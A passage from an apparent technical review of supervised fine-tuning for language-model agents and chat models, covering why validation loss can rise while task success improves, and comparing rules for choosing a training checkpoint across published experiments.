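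Many of the failures were format errors. In ScienceWorld, Agent-FLAN used ALFWorld's "go to" command to try to visit drawers and countertops, although neither the command nor those places existed there. The agents also repeated mistakes after receiving error feedback from the environment. In one Jericho game, Agent-FLAN kept trying to go to a cell, asked for the list of valid actions, ignored the list and tried the cell again.

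Small changes within ALFWorld caused trouble too. The researchers reworded commands in the instructions and changed the simulator to accept the new wording:

| Change to the commands | Agent-FLAN | AgentGym | AgentRefine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 67.2% | 61.9% | 44.8% |
| "clean … with" becomes "clean … using" (also for heating and cooling) | 21.6% | 29.1% | 50.0% |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 51.4% | 49.2% | 51.5% |
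| "take … from …" becomes "from … take …" | 27.6% | 32.8% | 54.5% |
| No space between an object's name and its number | 52.2% | 38.8% | 45.5% |

Agent-FLAN lost two thirds of its successes when the word "with" was changed to "using", though the tasks stayed the same. Its ability in ALFWorld also came from a tiny part of its data. When the researchers retrained it without the 672 ALFWorld examples among its 34,440 training examples, success there fell to 1.5%.

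AgentRefine's training data include mistakes followed by corrections. GPT-4o invented the environments and wrote both the game's and the player's turns. The loss excluded the player's mistaken turns, and including them reduced ALFWorld success from 48.5% to 29.9% in a smaller experiment. But the corrections do not explain the tolerance of new wording. A version trained without corrections averaged 48.8% on the original and reworded tasks, compared with 48.5% for the version trained with them. Halving the training data cut the average to 31.0%, so the amount and variety of data probably mattered more.

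The decoding method also changed which agent scored higher. With random sampling instead of greedy decoding, AgentRefine's average success in ALFWorld rose from 44.8% to 60.1%, while Agent-FLAN's fell from 67.2% to 54.7%. Randomness may help an agent break out of a loop if it has other reasonable actions to try.

Fu and colleagues trained their model for ten epochs and reported the checkpoint with the best average result. They did not show how success changed during training, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether the narrow agents gradually lost broader skills or never learned them.

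### Why some long runs helped and others did not

The web agent that collapsed and the agents that improved over fifty epochs differed in several ways at once:

| Condition | Web agent in Caccia and colleagues | Household and science agents in Ferraz and colleagues | Did either study test its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | two larger language models | a script | no |
| Reasoning text | present in some expert episodes | none | partly, by comparing datasets with and without reasoning |
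| Prompt | long instructions with a sample reply | short instructions with a list of command templates | no |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ in the run whose episodes they read | 5 × 10⁻⁵ with LoRA | partly, by comparing rates for the web agents |
| Amount of training | success had fallen by 10,240 samples | success often rose for tens of epochs | yes, but each in its own setting |

The amounts of training suggest that repetition did not cause the web agent's collapse. If its run drew on most of the 32,000 episodes, it collapsed before it had trained on all of them once. Ferraz and colleagues' ALFWorld agents, by contrast, trained on the same 1,704 episodes up to 50 times.

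The learning rates are harder to compare, because LoRA normally needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models on four non-agent business datasets. Validation loss was lowest at a rate of about 10⁻³ with LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁵ with full fine-tuning. Ferraz and colleagues trained at about a twentieth of that LoRA rate. If the web agent used full fine-tuning, its rate was about a third of the best rate for that method, so its training would have been more aggressive than theirs despite the lower learning rate.

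A low learning rate may also have made it safer for Ferraz and colleagues to keep the rate constant. O'Neill and colleagues found that a constant LoRA learning rate of 10⁻⁴ gave slightly lower loss than a falling one in all six comparisons. At 3 × 10⁻³, constant-rate runs ended with losses 1.7 to 5.0 higher than at their best checkpoints. Nobody has tested whether this difference explains the web agent's collapse, and lower rates did not raise the web agents' success on new WorkArena tasks.

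Reasoning text alone is unlikely to be the cause. The search agents in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* also wrote out their reasoning and improved after their first epoch, though only on new instances. Vattikonda and colleagues fine-tuned web agents on episodes that all contained reasoning, and the agents improved on new tasks. Mixing episodes with and without reasoning may be riskier than using either kind alone, but the comparison of datasets did not measure whether the agents stopped reasoning.

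The sample reply in the prompt would be the easiest difference to test. A developer could repeat the failing run with no sample reply, or with one whose element label changes each episode. If the agent still stopped reasoning and failed on new tasks, the copied click would be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause.

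## Evidence from fine-tuning outside interactive environments

Language models that never act in an environment can also improve while their validation loss rises, so the divergence does not require an environment that responds to the model's mistakes. Researchers who built chat models reported it several years before the agent studies, and later experiments on story writing, mathematics and business tasks measured the benefits and harms of the extra training.

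### Chat models trained past the loss minimum

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on hired labellers' answers to about 13,000 prompts. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but they trained for 16. Longer training improved both human ratings and scores from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer. They chose the final checkpoint by its reward-model score.

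They did treat overfitting as a problem when training the reward model. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and every pair of answers became one comparison. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons, the reward model overfitted within one epoch. Grouping the comparisons by prompt prevented this and improved both validation loss and accuracy. Loss and accuracy are closely linked for a reward model because it only has to tell which of two answers is better. A chat model can give many good answers to a prompt, but its validation loss depends on just one of them.

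In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 prompts and answers. Its answers improved while its perplexity on held-out answers rose, so they picked checkpoints by hand between epochs 5 and 10, using 50 development prompts. They suggest that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a model could get better at the format while getting worse at predicting the exact words of a reference answer.

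The development prompts came from the same group of people who wrote 200 of the training prompts, so they tested mostly familiar kinds of request. Zhou and colleagues also rated the model's answers to 20 prompts whose format was unlike anything in the training data. They rated 45% of these answers excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in a broader sample of 50. But they rated only the finished model's answers, so these results do not show whether the later epochs helped with unfamiliar prompts.

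Neither project published how much early stopping would have reduced quality. In a later chat model, choosing a checkpoint by judging its answers instead of by held-out loss apparently raised the win rate on a standard benchmark from 16.5% to 29.8%, according to *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024).

### Better stories from a much higher loss

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) deliberately overfitted several pretrained models by training them for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. Training loss dropped close to zero, but validation loss never fell, so early stopping would have kept the original model.

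The researchers then gave each model the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News, and had it continue them with greedy decoding. Human raters compared each continuation with the real one. The table gives each model's perplexity on the openings and the share of its longer continuations that raters preferred to the real text or considered equally good:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Raters' approval before | Raters' approval after |
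|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 245 | 467 | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 34 | 545 | 17.1% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 389 | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29 | 255 | 34.4% | 52.4% |

For the 8B Llama model, this is a rise in loss from 3.6 to 6.0 per token.

Part of the gain comes from reduced repetition. With greedy decoding, the original models often repeated themselves, and one wrote the same sentence about a cricketer's batting average over and over. Random sampling also reduces repetition, and it raised the original 8B Llama model's approval to 38.5% without further training. The overfitted models still did better than the original models did with sampling, by 4 to 13 percentage points for the three smaller models.

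The overfitted models used greedy decoding, so greater confidence alone cannot explain these gains. Overfitting must also have changed which tokens ranked first. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that training to a very low loss teaches a model to rank acceptable tokens highest, even when it gives the actual next word of a new text almost no probability. They did not test this explanation separately.

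The models rarely copied their training data. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with it, and preventing the models from copying hardly changed the ratings. However, the models' top predictions were partly arbitrary. When the researchers trained the 8B Llama model on the same passages in a different order, about 30% of its top predictions changed.

The raters judged which text they preferred, not whether it was true. In one published example, the original Llama model correctly gave 1804 as the year the states ratified the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution, while the overfitted model gave 1805, though both continuations contain other errors. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell from 65.4% to 58.9%, while DeepSeek's fell by only two points.

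### The gap between right and wrong answers

Ni and colleagues looked more closely at how a model can choose better while predicting worse. They trained a one-billion-weight model from scratch on 1.5 billion tokens of text, repeated for 64 epochs. During training, they gave it multiple-choice questions and recorded the negative log-probability of the right answer and the average for the wrong ones. The model picks the option with the lowest value, so what matters is the gap:

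$$
\Delta = \overline{\mathrm{NLL}}_{\text{wrong}}-\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{right}}
$$

After validation loss began to rise, the values for both right and wrong answers rose. The values for wrong answers rose faster, so the gap kept widening.

Suppose the value for the right answer rises from 2.0 to 2.5 and the average for the wrong ones rises from 2.2 to 3.2. The right answer is now less probable, but it is twice as probable as a typical wrong answer, up from 1.2 times. Ni and colleagues measured something close to this in an actual training run, where the ten-decision example showed it only by arithmetic. Their measurement is more direct evidence for the mechanism than a divergence between a loss curve and a success curve.

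The average gap can widen without producing more right answers, because the increase may come from questions the model already answered correctly. But in these experiments, benchmark accuracy also often kept rising after validation loss had started to rise. Accuracy eventually fell in some runs, such as one that repeated half a billion tokens 192 times.

This was pretraining, so it provides only limited evidence about fine-tuned agents. The model started with random weights and was still learning the language and basic facts when its validation loss began to rise. A fine-tuned agent already has that knowledge and could lose some of it. The researchers also measured validation loss on general web text, whereas an agent's validation loss is measured on recordings of the tasks it is learning.

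### Many passes over a few worked solutions

Kopiczko and colleagues tested repetition in fine-tuning, on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Each run made the same number of updates, 51,200, with one example per update. One run might go through 51,200 examples once, while another went through 400 examples 128 times. The average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions was:

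| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repetition helped all three models at first, although validation loss kept rising. Olmo's score then levelled off, while the smallest model's fell to less than half of its best. The researchers found that gains ended at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token of its training data, and they suggest watching for that point instead of the validation loss. This would have worked well for Olmo, but Qwen3-4B did best at 8 epochs, when it predicted 96.1% of training tokens correctly, and had already declined by 16 epochs, when it predicted 99.9%.

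Much of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers within the 30,000-token limit. A model that was still reasoning at the limit had usually given no answer to grade. Olmo finished 24% of its attempts after one epoch and about 89% after 32.

The models did not need correct solutions to learn this. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Olmo for 16 epochs on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. It scored 40.0% on one of the mathematics competitions and 33.3% on the other, compared with 37.3% and 34.2% after training on correct solutions. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made them more useful for training, but the result fits Zhou and colleagues' idea that fine-tuning largely teaches a way of answering.

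These were separate runs with different amounts of data, so the table does not show how one agent would change with longer training on a fixed dataset. Kopiczko and colleagues also found no more forgetting after many epochs on a small dataset than after one epoch on a large one. Other researchers did find damage when they tested tasks outside the training data.

### Damage outside the main test

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the epoch-10 checkpoint of one LoRA run had several times the perplexity of the epoch-3 checkpoint but slightly higher accuracy.

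It did worse on less familiar tests. The researchers added a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" to the GSM8K problems, and also used six other benchmarks that differed more from the training data:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K with an added opening | Six other benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Epoch 3 | 75.6% | 74.1% | 60.2% |
| Epoch 10 | 76.4% | 72.4% | 58.1% |
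| Average of the two sets of weights | 78.5% | not reported | 61.4% |

The later model also gave less varied answers. When both models made three or more attempts at each problem, the earlier one was more likely to solve it at least once.

The two-point drop on the other benchmarks is small and uneven. Almost half of it comes from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of these failures probably came from answers in the wrong format. The later model did better on another of the six benchmarks, a harder mathematics test.

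In a related comparison, accuracy on the less familiar benchmarks peaked at 71.3% after the first epoch. It was 70.6% at epoch 2, where validation perplexity was lowest, and 67.9% at epoch 9, where accuracy on familiar problems was highest. (These averages are higher than those in the table, apparently because they exclude MMLU.) Early stopping would have been better for unfamiliar problems in that run. With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, it would have made no difference, because accuracy was 65.5% at both the perplexity minimum and the end of training.

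Ruan and colleagues also changed the training loss so that it gave less weight to tokens the model already predicted confidently:

$$
L=-\sum_t (1-p_t)\log p_t
$$

Here p_t is the probability of the correct token. A token with a probability of 0.99 keeps 1% of its usual weight, while one with a probability of 0.5 keeps half. With this loss, accuracy on the six benchmarks rose slightly, from 60.2% at epoch 3 to 60.9% at epoch 10, and perplexity at epoch 10 was less than half that with the ordinary loss. This suggests that pushing already confident predictions towards certainty did more of the damage than seeing the examples again.

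In experiments on business datasets, O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs in separate runs. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs, then rose for every combination of model, method and task, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. A language model scored how well each fine-tuned model did the task it was trained on. The researchers write that this score "holds or rises" through eight epochs, but conclude that it does not improve past about two. The score also favours long training, because the researchers had revised the training examples until those examples passed the same kind of evaluation.

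They also ran IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. Before fine-tuning, the 8B Qwen model scored 0.78. After full fine-tuning on a customer-support task, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. Scores fell with further epochs in about half of the combinations. LoRA and full fine-tuning lowered scores by similar amounts.

Someone who read the loss curve correctly could still miss a decline in the model's ability to follow other instructions. In one test on the support task, the 8B Qwen model trained for eight epochs with a constant learning rate had a validation loss of 0.13 and an IFEval score of 0.15. A run whose learning rate fell as usual had a similar loss, 0.14, but an IFEval score of 0.39. The recordings of the support task evidently contained little that would show whether the model could still follow other instructions.

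Each fine-tuned model also did worse than the original on the other three business tasks. At the longest training length, the average drops in score ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 on the judges' scales. These tasks differed from one another much more than heating a mug differs from cleaning one, so an agent's performance might drop less on new task types in a familiar environment.

O'Neill and colleagues recommend adding new examples instead of repeating old ones, which seems to contradict Kopiczko and colleagues, but the two groups used different measures. In O'Neill and colleagues' direct comparison, 10,000 new examples gave a lower validation loss than repeated passes over 5,000 in all 12 cases. Kopiczko and colleagues measured problems solved, and repetition gave better results even though it raised the loss. The tasks also differed, since the business tasks may hardly require finishing very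 long solutions.

### Where a lower loss was a good sign

The same business datasets provide some of the best evidence in favour of validation loss. O'Neill and colleagues compared 220 one-epoch runs of two 8B models that differed in learning rate and batch size. For a given model and training method, runs with lower loss generally had higher judged quality. Rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean loss ranked the runs perfectly. Validation loss was useful for choosing a learning rate on these tasks, but a poor guide to how judged quality changed with more epochs. It was also unreliable for comparing model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower losses on some tasks than Qwen models of similar size, but worse judged results.

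Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reached a similar conclusion with much smaller models. Their 150-million-parameter model, pretrained on 75 million tokens, reached its lowest validation loss at epoch 16. They then tried to delay overfitting by altering the training text, for example by replacing some input tokens at random or having the model predict passages backwards. The best combination of these changes lowered the minimum loss from 4.00 to 3.79.

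All seven models trained on altered text had lower losses than the ordinary model and higher average accuracy on five benchmarks. But the model with the lowest loss came second in accuracy, and the most accurate model had the fourth-lowest loss. The rank correlation between low loss and high accuracy is about 0.6 across all eight models, and about 0.4 without the ordinary model.

Even in the broad pattern, the differences are small. Average accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 43.3%, and much of that spread came from COPA, a reasoning test with 100 questions. Without COPA, the eight models were within 1.3 points of one another, and one of the seven did slightly worse than the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues tested each model at its own loss minimum, so they did not examine whether further training would have helped.

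### How far the results apply to agents

Some causes of the mismatch between validation loss and task success, such as growing confidence, don't depend on an interactive environment, so they should apply to agents too. Generating text also involves a mild form of the problem agents face in rollouts, because each new token depends on the model's own earlier ones. A story model that repeats one sentence resembles an ALFWorld agent that repeats a failed command.

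The damage that Ruan and O'Neill found could also occur in agents. It resembles what happened to the web agent that stopped reasoning and to the household agents that failed when a command changed from "with" to "using". Neither success on familiar tasks nor validation loss would necessarily reveal such damage.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ferraz and colleagues, whose agents often got better at new task types for tens of epochs. The difference may depend on what the original model could already do. O'Neill and colleagues' model already followed most instructions, so fine-tuning could make it much worse. Ministral initially completed none of the hard ALFWorld tasks, so it could only improve, while Qwen 2.5-7B, which could already do some of them, got slightly worse. But Gemma also began at zero and barely improved, so a low starting point does not guarantee much improvement.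 No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

None of these experiments can show how a wrong action affects the rest of an agent's task. A mistake halfway through a mathematics problem does not change the problem, and the model may still notice the mistake and correct it, but an agent's mistake can change the web page or use up steps the agent needs later. Greater confidence could therefore help a story model escape a loop but keep an agent in one if the agent becomes certain of a command that does not work. Learning to finish raised Olmo's scores because unfinished solutions received no credit, but a search agent that learns to answer sooner may stop before it has found the evidence it needs.

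## Trials of rules for choosing a checkpoint

A developer who stops trusting validation loss still needs a rule for choosing a checkpoint, and the new rule may be no better. Researchers can compare rules fairly by finishing the training runs first, applying every rule to the same saved checkpoints, and testing the chosen checkpoints on new questions. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compares rules this way, using 60 fine-tuning runs on mathematics problems.

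### Four rules, sixty training runs

The runs covered 19 configurations of model, data and training method, mostly with three random seeds each. The models had between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights, and nearly all the runs used LoRA. A run went through its data about three or nine times and produced 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. The researchers compared four rules:

- Lowest loss: keep the checkpoint with the lowest average loss per token on the reference solutions to the validation problems.
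- Generated accuracy: have every checkpoint answer the validation problems with greedy decoding, and keep the one with the most correct answers.
- Checkpoint agreement: find the commonest answer to each validation problem among all the checkpoints, and keep the checkpoint that gives the commonest answer most often.
- Last checkpoint: keep the final one without any validation.

For a checkpoint c and a set V of validation problems, the agreement score is

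$$
\text{agreement}(c)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}\mathbf{1}\left[a_c(x)=a^*(x)\right]
$$

where a_c(x) is the checkpoint's answer to problem x, a*(x) is the commonest answer, and the bracket counts 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. If five checkpoints answer a problem with 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, the three that answered 12 each get a point. The rule needs no answer key, but it also rewards any mistake that most checkpoints share.

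Chang and colleagues gave the first three rules the same 305 to 313 validation problems and tested every choice on separate problems. They then repeated the comparison on commonsense questions, with 12 new runs, 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions. For the repeat, they fixed the procedure before training and the choices before testing. The differences in test accuracy, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

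| Rule | Mathematics, against lowest loss | Mathematics, against last checkpoint | Commonsense, against lowest loss | Commonsense, against last checkpoint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Generated accuracy | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
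| Lowest loss | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Both rules based on the models' answers did better than choosing by validation loss, but neither was clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint. In these runs, choosing by loss did worse on average than keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no validation. This was still true when the researchers considered only every fourth checkpoint, so an unusually large number of candidates does not explain the result.

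The mathematics result makes it unlikely that choosing a checkpoint by generated accuracy gains more than about a third of a point over using the last checkpoint, averaged over configurations like these. The interval includes zero, but that does not prove that the two rules are equally good. Choosing by generated accuracy did better in nine configurations and worse in ten. With only 32 validation problems, it did 0.31 points worse than the last checkpoint, though that interval also includes zero. In a separate test on 12 of the runs, with 1,024 distinct school mathematics problems, it did 0.35 points better, with an interval from −0.36 to 1.34.

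The last checkpoint may have compared well because Chang and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily during training, which favours late checkpoints. It would have been a riskier choice in Ferraz and colleagues' runs, which had sharp late drops, and a bad choice for Shou and colleagues' controller model.

### How luck produces a best checkpoint

The median gap between the best and worst checkpoint in these runs was 3.5 points. The checkpoint with the highest test score beat the last one by 0.97 points on average, but the rules recovered almost none of that difference because much of it was due to chance.

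Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%, and a developer tests each of them on 100 tasks. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of ten independent scores lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the winner of n-task tests at a true success rate p will score about

$$
p+1.54\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

which is 57.7% here. The last checkpoint averages 50%, so choosing the winner appears to gain almost eight points. On fresh tasks the winner also averages 50%, and the gain disappears. This is same-item bias, which arises when the same tasks serve both to choose a checkpoint and to report its score.

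The bias shrinks as the number of tasks grows. It would be almost ten points with 61 tasks, the number of hard ALFWorld tasks in Ferraz and colleagues' split, and 1.4 points with 3,000. It also shrinks if the checkpoints tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, as neighbouring ones often do. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.75, the bias with 100 tasks would be 3.8 points instead of 7.7.

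Chang and colleagues measured the bias in 75 actual runs, including some on commonsense questions. For each run, they randomly split the test questions into two halves 200 times. Each time, they picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the last one on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half (interval −0.22 to 0.34).

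Checkpoint agreement showed a smaller bias, with a gain of 0.28 points on the first half and a loss of 0.03 on the second, although it did not use the correct answers. The most common answer is presumably right more often than not, so a checkpoint that happens to match it on one set of questions also tends to score well on that set. Even a rule that does not use the correct answers therefore needs to be tested on fresh questions.

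The problem also occurs outside language models. *Amplified Early Stopping Bias* reports that using the same data to decide when to stop training a network and to estimate its performance overstates that performance, especially with deeper networks and small datasets.

A separate test set corrects the reported score without improving the choice of checkpoint. If the differences between checkpoints are small compared with the noise in the development scores, the developer will get an unbiased estimate for a checkpoint picked almost at random.

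### Published best checkpoints for agents

The search agents in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* lost 2.1 to 6.7 points when validation loss chose the checkpoint, several times as much as Chang and colleagues' models lost. But choosing by task success gained very little over keeping the last checkpoint. In the four seven-epoch runs, the best checkpoint beat the last by 0.3, 0.9, 0 and 0 points on the development questions, and these gains are not corrected for chance. These runs are strong evidence against choosing by validation loss, but they give little reason to test every checkpoint instead of keeping the last.

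A late peak needs less allowance for luck if it falls on the final checkpoint, because a developer who made no selection would have kept that one anyway. Two versions of the agent in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* peaked at their final checkpoint. The researchers stopped training there, partly because the rising validation loss suggested a risk of overfitting.

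*Turbo Harness* (2026) describes a model that edits a coding agent's harness, the software that connects the agent's language model to its tools. The researchers chose a checkpoint of this editor by running the coding agent once on 99 validation issues. With Haiku as the coding model, the editor from step 60 gave the highest pass rate, 52.5%, but they excluded it because its outputs had lost almost all their variety. They kept step 10, which passed 49.5%. The two checkpoints differ by only three issues, and a second run could easily have reversed their order. The researchers measured the final results on separate test issues, so this noise affects which editor they kept but does not inflate its reported score.

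*Paritok-4B* (2026) presents a model that shortens the text a coding agent has to read. Its developers ignored the training loss and compared checkpoints on 100 out-of-distribution examples. The final checkpoint matched the teacher model's wording best, but it was the least likely to leave text out, even though the model's purpose is to shorten text. They released the checkpoint from step 2,000 because it was the only one to pass all four of their tests on real workloads, and they warn that a reader who repeats the published comparison will choose step 2,200 instead. With only four tests, luck could have had a large effect on the result, but the developers did disclose the basis for their choice.

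### Choosing afterwards and deciding when to stop

*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) found that a measure can be good for ranking the checkpoints of a finished run but bad for deciding when to stop training. To stop early, a developer must also judge, without seeing the rest of the run, whether a better checkpoint is coming.

They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a 50-layer network on two image datasets. For each rule, they calculated how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score at any epoch. The table shows the 95th percentile of that shortfall, the level exceeded in about 5% of cases, for the tabular networks trained with ordinary log loss. Macro-F1 is a classification score that gives rare and common classes equal weight.

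| Test measure | Procedure | Choose by log loss | Choose by the test measure itself |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | after the full run | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Accuracy | early stopping | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1 | after the full run | 31.2% | 17.1% |
| Macro-F1 | early stopping | 33.5% | 43.4% |

When the full run was available, choosing the checkpoint by accuracy worked better than choosing it by loss. Loss was safer for early stopping because the procedure ended training after 20 epochs without improvement, and accuracy can stay level for that long and then rise again.

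Even a developer who measures an agent's task success could also stop training too early, at the first plateau. In one ALFWorld experiment from *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, success in unseen rooms was no higher after the second and third epochs than after the first, and then jumped. A developer who stopped after two epochs without improvement would have kept the first checkpoint, the same mistake that validation loss caused in the search agents.

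The loss was not safer everywhere. On the images, with networks trained on the log loss, the shortfall in accuracy under early stopping was 18.3% when the log loss decided and 3.0% when accuracy did. An alternative called C-Loss did better still, at 1.6%. For a gap u between the correct label and the model's output, C-Loss is

$$
1-e^{-2u^2}
$$

which can never exceed 1, however confident the mistake. Its success on the images fits the explanation that a few very confident errors are what make the log loss misleading.

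An earlier version of the study advised against choosing by accuracy in general, but it included datasets with as few as 89 examples, where validation accuracy can take only a few values. The revised version excludes datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples and recommends no single measure. In both versions, some of the shortfall from the best test score is luck, because the researchers found that best score by looking at the test data. This affects every rule alike, so the comparison between rules is still fair. None of the networks was a language model.

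### A checkpoint for further training

Validation loss has its best support where fine-tuning is only the first stage. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, fine-tuned two models on worked mathematics solutions, varying the number of examples and epochs. They then gave each resulting model the same reinforcement learning with GRPO, and checked which measurement taken before that stage had best forecast the final ranking. The rank correlations between forecast and outcome were:

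| Basis of the forecast | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy after SFT | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on held-out reasoning examples | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Extra epochs of SFT often improved a model's accuracy but reduced its later gains from reinforcement learning. In one case, eight epochs gave better accuracy than two on the same data, but a worse model after reinforcement learning. Repetition was not always harmful, however. Two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

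The best model to use now can be the wrong one to train further. Suppose Model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while Model B solves each problem 40% of the time. Model A is more accurate, at 50% against 40%. But GRPO learns by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem, and Model A never produces both. Model B can produce both on every problem, and with 64 attempts at each it would solve practically all of them, while Model A would still solve only half.

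Kang and colleagues estimate this 64-attempt measure from n = 256 attempts per problem. If c of them are correct, the chance that a random group of k = 64 contains at least one correct attempt is

$$
1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}
$$

A model that solves a problem in 8 of 256 attempts, about 3% of the time, scores 90% on it. This would be a strange way to rank agents for deployment, but it makes sense for a model that will be trained further.

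The same reasoning may explain why the loss is useful here. The loss is high when a model gives almost no probability to a good solution other than the one it would choose. This low probability hardly affects an agent that acts greedily, but reinforcement learning cannot reward a solution that the model never tries. Vattikonda and colleagues' web agents likewise did best when their training switched to reinforcement learning early in SFT.

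The evidence covers mathematics and separate training runs, not agents or neighbouring checkpoints of one run. The researchers left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of the main comparison because its final results were much the same whichever SFT it had received. They also recorded the best result from several reinforcement learning runs and checkpoints for each model, so the outcomes being predicted partly reflect luck. Validation loss cannot be used to compare models trained on different datasets, because the validation examples will resemble some of those datasets more than others. The 64-attempt measure still worked for these comparisons, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

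### Averaging checkpoints, and scoring them from the training log

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints avoids having to pick one. It improved results in Ruan and colleagues' mathematics runs and steadied Block and colleagues' simulated walkers, but neither experiment involved a language-model agent. For such agents, averaging is a promising but unproven alternative, worth testing alongside single checkpoints. Averaging LoRA checkpoints requires averaging the products BA, because averaging the matrices B and A separately gives a different result.

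Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, proposed a rule for reinforcement learning that needs no extra tests:

1. Record the reward for each training question and the average negative log-probability of the model's answers, which serves as a measure of its uncertainty.
2. From the 100 training steps before a checkpoint, take the few percent of questions on which the model was most uncertain.
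3. Keep the checkpoint with the highest average reward on these questions.

The researchers tested the rule on three models with at most about a billion weights. After training on school mathematics, the checkpoint it chose scored higher than the last one in 8 of 12 comparisons, but most of the differences were within the variation between random seeds. The clearest gain was on a set of 500 competition problems, where Falcon3-1B scored 20.2% instead of 17.5%. The researchers set the share of uncertain questions separately for each model, an adjustment that the last-checkpoint rule does not allow. The rule also scores each checkpoint on different questions, so a checkpoint can win because its questions were easier. Developers who use only SFT cannot apply the rule, since their training logs contain no rewards.

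### Choosing for unfamiliar tasks

All of these rules assume that the tasks used to choose resemble the tasks the agent will face. Researchers in image recognition have long worked on cases where they do not, such as a classifier that learns from photographs and sketches and must then recognise cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways to choose among models for a new domain:

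- Familiar domains: keep the model that is most accurate on held-out images from the training domains.
- Left-out domain: train several times with the same settings, leaving out a different training domain each time, and measure accuracy on the missing one. Choose the settings with the best average, then retrain on all the training domains.
- Test domain: keep the model that is most accurate on images from the new domain itself.

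They tried 20 random combinations of training settings for each method on seven datasets. With ordinary training, average accuracy in the new domain was:

| Datasets | Familiar domains | Left-out domain | Test domain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All seven | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Without Colored MNIST | 69.5% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

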